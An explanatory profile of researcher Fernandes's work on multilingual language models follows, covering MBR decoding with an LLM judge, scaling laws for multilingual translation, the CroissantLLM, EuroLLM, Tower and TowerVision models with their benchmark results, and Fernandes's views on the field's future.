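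For the comparisons, the team used Prometheus 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters specialised for judging text. It scores an answer to a request from 1 to 5, using a second answer as the reference. The team generated 30 answers to each request with five Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and picked the answer with the highest average score.

Wu and colleagues tested MBR decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with answers from GPT-4. MBR decoding raised the win rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points. When Prometheus 2 scored each answer without a reference, the gain was only 1.7 points. With MBR decoding, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 23.4% of comparisons, slightly more than the 22.8% won by the 70-billion-parameter version without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge may be more accurate when it can compare an answer with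 a reference, and that averaging its scores reduces the effect of its mistakes. The gains were largest in writing tasks and smaller in mathematics and coding.

To avoid generating 30 answers each time, the team also trained models on the results of MBR decoding. They generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 requests, paired the best with the worst and trained the model to prefer the best. They did this three times, with new requests each time. When writing a single answer, a 13-billion-parameter model increased its share of wins from 8.2% to 15.3% after this training, compared with 13.6% for the original model with MBR decoding. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 5.2% to 8.9%, below the 10.0% it had reached with MBR decoding.

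These figures come from one language model's evaluation of answers that another had selected, so they could reflect preferences that the two models share. Wu and colleagues report that their human study supports the automatic results.

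## What has Fernandes built, and what does Fernandes say about the future of language models?

A team that trains one model on several languages has to decide how much of the training each language should get, and trying many mixtures on a large model takes too much compute. Fernandes worked on this problem at Google. The resulting method was used to choose the training data for CroissantLLM and EuroLLM, two open language models that Fernandes later helped build.

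### Dividing a model between languages

In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained over 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most experiments combined two language pairs: English to German and to Chinese, English to German and to French, or German and Chinese to English. The team tried nine splits of the training between the two pairs, with one pair's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Each pair had at least 600 million sentences, so the main limit on a model was its size.

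For each language pair, the loss (the cross-entropy on test translations) followed the same kind of curve:

L = β × N^(−α) + L∞

N is the number of parameters, α sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Changing the training mixture changed only β. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the model's size would remove about 19% of the loss above L∞, whether German made up 10% or 90% of the mixture.

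The team then worked out how much of a model each language pair effectively gets. They defined the effective number of parameters, N_eff, as the size of a model trained on that pair alone that would reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives:

N_eff / N = (β₁ / βₚ)^(1/α)

Here βₚ is the value for a pair with share p of the training, and β₁ the value for a model trained only on that pair. The right-hand side does not contain N, so the fraction is the same for small and large models. A team can therefore measure it on small models and predict how a large one will do, even with a mixture nobody has tried. To fill in the untried mixtures, the paper fits this curve:

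f(p) = p + c₁ × p^c₂ × (1 − p)^c₃

The first term is the value for a language pair if the languages neither helped nor hindered each other. The second is a bonus from training them together and has three constants estimated from the data. For English to German and Chinese, the predictions matched the measured results almost perfectly.

The bonus was small for translation out of English. A billion-parameter model with 30% of its training on German did about as well in German as a German-only model with 300 million parameters. The bonus was larger at the extremes. With a 5% share, German got the equivalent of over 150 million parameters instead of the expected 50 million. Translation into English got an even larger bonus, over six times the expected capacity at a 5% share.

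French and Chinese were about equally good partners for German, although many researchers believed that related languages help each other more. This result may not hold for languages with little training text, which the study left for future work.

### CroissantLLM

The first of the two models was CroissantLLM, a French–English model with 1.3 billion parameters (Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In the CMU Portugal interview, Fernandes recalls leading its training. The *CroissantLLM* paper links to training code under the account name CoderPat, which also appears on Fernandes's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

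Most language models at the time learned mainly from English. The team tested whether to split the text equally between English and French, which seemed the obvious alternative, because the two languages differ in the quality of the available text and training on one can help with the other. They trained small models of three sizes on three mixtures and fitted the scaling law to the results, which predicted the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter test model almost exactly. Raising French from half to three quarters of the French and English text would have improved the model's French only slightly and made its English much worse, so the team chose equal shares.

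The team trained the final model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 115 times the amount that would make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute at this size. The aim was a model that needs little compute to run once trained, so that it can run even on a phone. The team had only 303 billion tokens of French, so they used them about four times in training.

CroissantLLM averaged 50% on French multiple-choice tests, while TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained mostly on English, averaged 42%. In English, CroissantLLM scored 59% and TinyLlama 61%, so the extra French did little harm to CroissantLLM's English. The gap was smaller on trivia questions about France. After the same chat training, CroissantLLM answered 47.1% correctly and TinyLlama 44.5%, although asking the questions in English may have favoured TinyLlama. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored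 far higher than either model on the multiple-choice tests in both languages. Faysse and colleagues write that CroissantLLM's trouble with complex reasoning "underlines the importance of scale for more abstract tasks".

### EuroLLM

EuroLLM covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. Fernandes wrote the main code for pre-training, which the team adapted from CroissantLLM. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Pedro Martins, the lead author, led EuroLLM's training runs, and Fernandes says of the rest of the work, "I mostly helped out discussing design decisions."

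*EuroLLM* (Martins, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first model in September 2024. It had 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens and could handle 4,096 tokens at a time, or several pages of text. The team used Fernandes's law in a new way, to decide how much of the data should be texts paired with their translations. They trained small models with 0%, 25% and 37.5% of such data. Adding paired texts greatly improved predictions on translated text without harming those on web pages or Wikipedia, but going beyond 25% added little, and the team settled on 20%.

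After the same fine-tuning, the model translated better than Google's Gemma-2b in every language pair tested and came close to Gemma-7b. It did worse than Gemma-2b, which is somewhat larger, on science exam questions.

A version with 9 billion parameters followed in December 2024. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) lists Fernandes among seven core contributors. The model again trained on about 4 trillion tokens. English fell from 50% of the data to 32.5% for roughly the last tenth of training. In a short final phase, code and mathematics rose to 23% of the data, which improved results on exam questions but slightly lowered them on a test of common sense.

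The 22-billion-parameter version came out in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* page. Its technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos, Alves and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026, and Fernandes is sixth of its 18 authors. *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*, an announcement by the French partner CentraleSupélec, names Miguel Moura Ramos and Duarte Alves as key players in the Lisbon team. Fernandes therefore probably contributed less to this version than to the earlier models.

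EuroLLM-22B was also trained on about 4 trillion tokens and can handle longer texts than the first versions. The table shows average scores from the technical report across the EU's official languages. The translation scores are COMET scores on two WMT test sets.

| Model | Parameters | Knowledge | Mathematics | Translation, 2024 | Translation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 61.5 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
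| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 65.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 61.7 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | 68.2 | 88.8 | 74.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 70.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 75.8 | 89.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 |

EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus, a Swiss model over three times its size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, on three of the four measures. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was well ahead of EuroLLM-22B on knowledge and mathematics. Google released Gemma 3 but not its training data, so the report puts it in a separate category from "fully open" models such as EuroLLM, Apertus and OLMo. EuroLLM's strength is translation, where it was close to the best models in the comparison.

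### Tower and the addition of images

The Tower models were cheaper to build because they started from an existing model, Meta's Llama 2. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on another 20 billion tokens in 10 languages. A third of these tokens came from sentences paired with their translations. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as translating and correcting translations. Fernandes was the ninth of 13 authors. Fernandes's colleagues later trained the Tower models on preferences between translations.

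On WMT's 2023 texts, the 13-billion-parameter Tower scored 85.1 on COMET for translation out of English, compared with 83.0 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 86.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage grew with sentence length.

In the interview, Fernandes was interested in adding vision to EuroLLM and in whether vision might help models learn new languages and translation skills. In June 2025, Slator's *Europe’s Large Multilingual Vision-Language Models Hit the Stage* reported the preview release of EuroVLM, which adds vision to EuroLLM. The larger model, *EuroVLM-9B-Preview*, comes from UTTER, the EU-funded project behind the EuroLLM models. Fernandes's account is the only contributor listed on its Hugging Face page, so Fernandes probably had a direct role, though uploading files does not show who trained the model. UTTER's *Model Card for EuroVLM-9B-Preview* warns that the model "has not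 been fully aligned to human preferences" and may produce false or harmful statements.

In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) extended a later version of Tower to handle images. Fernandes and André Viveiros were joint first authors. An image encoder turns a picture into 729 vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the form in which the language model receives words. The team first trained only the projector, on English captions, and then the whole system on text and images in 20 languages and dialects. Much of the multilingual data was machine-translated. For one large set of captions, the team kept only translations that scored at least 0.85 on a quality estimation model. Fernandes's earlier work used metrics in a similar way.

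On a test in 23 languages, the larger TowerVision model, with 9 billion parameters, correctly answered 85.2% of questions about culturally specific images, compared with 84.5% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. TowerVision was much weaker at reading text in images, scoring 56.3% against 78.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Viveiros and colleagues suspect that their data had too few examples of this.

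TowerVision's results give only limited support to the idea that seeing an image improves translation. It had the best scores on a standard set of image captions, but many of those captions are probably clear without the image. A harder test uses ambiguous sentences, where the English word "glasses", for example, could mean spectacles or things to drink from, and only the picture shows which. On that test TowerVision came first in French, with 78.8%, but trailed the best model by 3 to 5 points in German, Russian and Chinese.

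With the same amount of data, models trained on all 20 languages and dialects did better than models trained on 10, even in the original 10. The Google study had found little benefit from adding languages for translation out of English, but its models had far more data for each language.

### Views on the future

In the CMU Portugal interview, from late 2024 or 2025, Fernandes says that Europe has mostly been a "follower" in language models and that EuroLLM shows it can lead. Fernandes also thinks European models give Europe sovereignty, because they let Europeans prioritize all their languages and not just English. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of EuroLLM-22B, *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*, makes a similar case.

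The results support the point about languages, but the independence is only partial. EuroLLM-9B learned partly from examples generated by Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3, and the Tower models started from Meta's and Google's models.

Fernandes also predicted more models that are smaller but trained on very high-quality data, with the field "finally getting over the idea that scale is all you need". Some of the 2026 results fit this prediction. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on all four measures in the table. Better fine-tuning also raised EuroLLM-9B's knowledge score from 55.0 to 61.5, about level with the 61.2 of an earlier EuroLLM-22B. But size still helped within each family, and the EuroLLM team moved from 1.7 billion to 22 billion parameters. The comparison also leaves out the largest commercial models, so it cannot show how much they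 gain from scale. Fernandes has since co-written a paper on how design decisions other than scale affect language models, listed on dblp as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025).

Fernandes expected the future of the field to depend less on new and better models than on applying them to new problems and making it easier for people and machines to work together. Fernandes planned to take several months off after the PhD to think about what to do next, and might then move to more applied work, such as drug discovery or better mental health treatments. The interview does not cover AI risk or governance, and a brief search found no talks or posts by Fernandes, or letters Fernandes had signed, on either subject.
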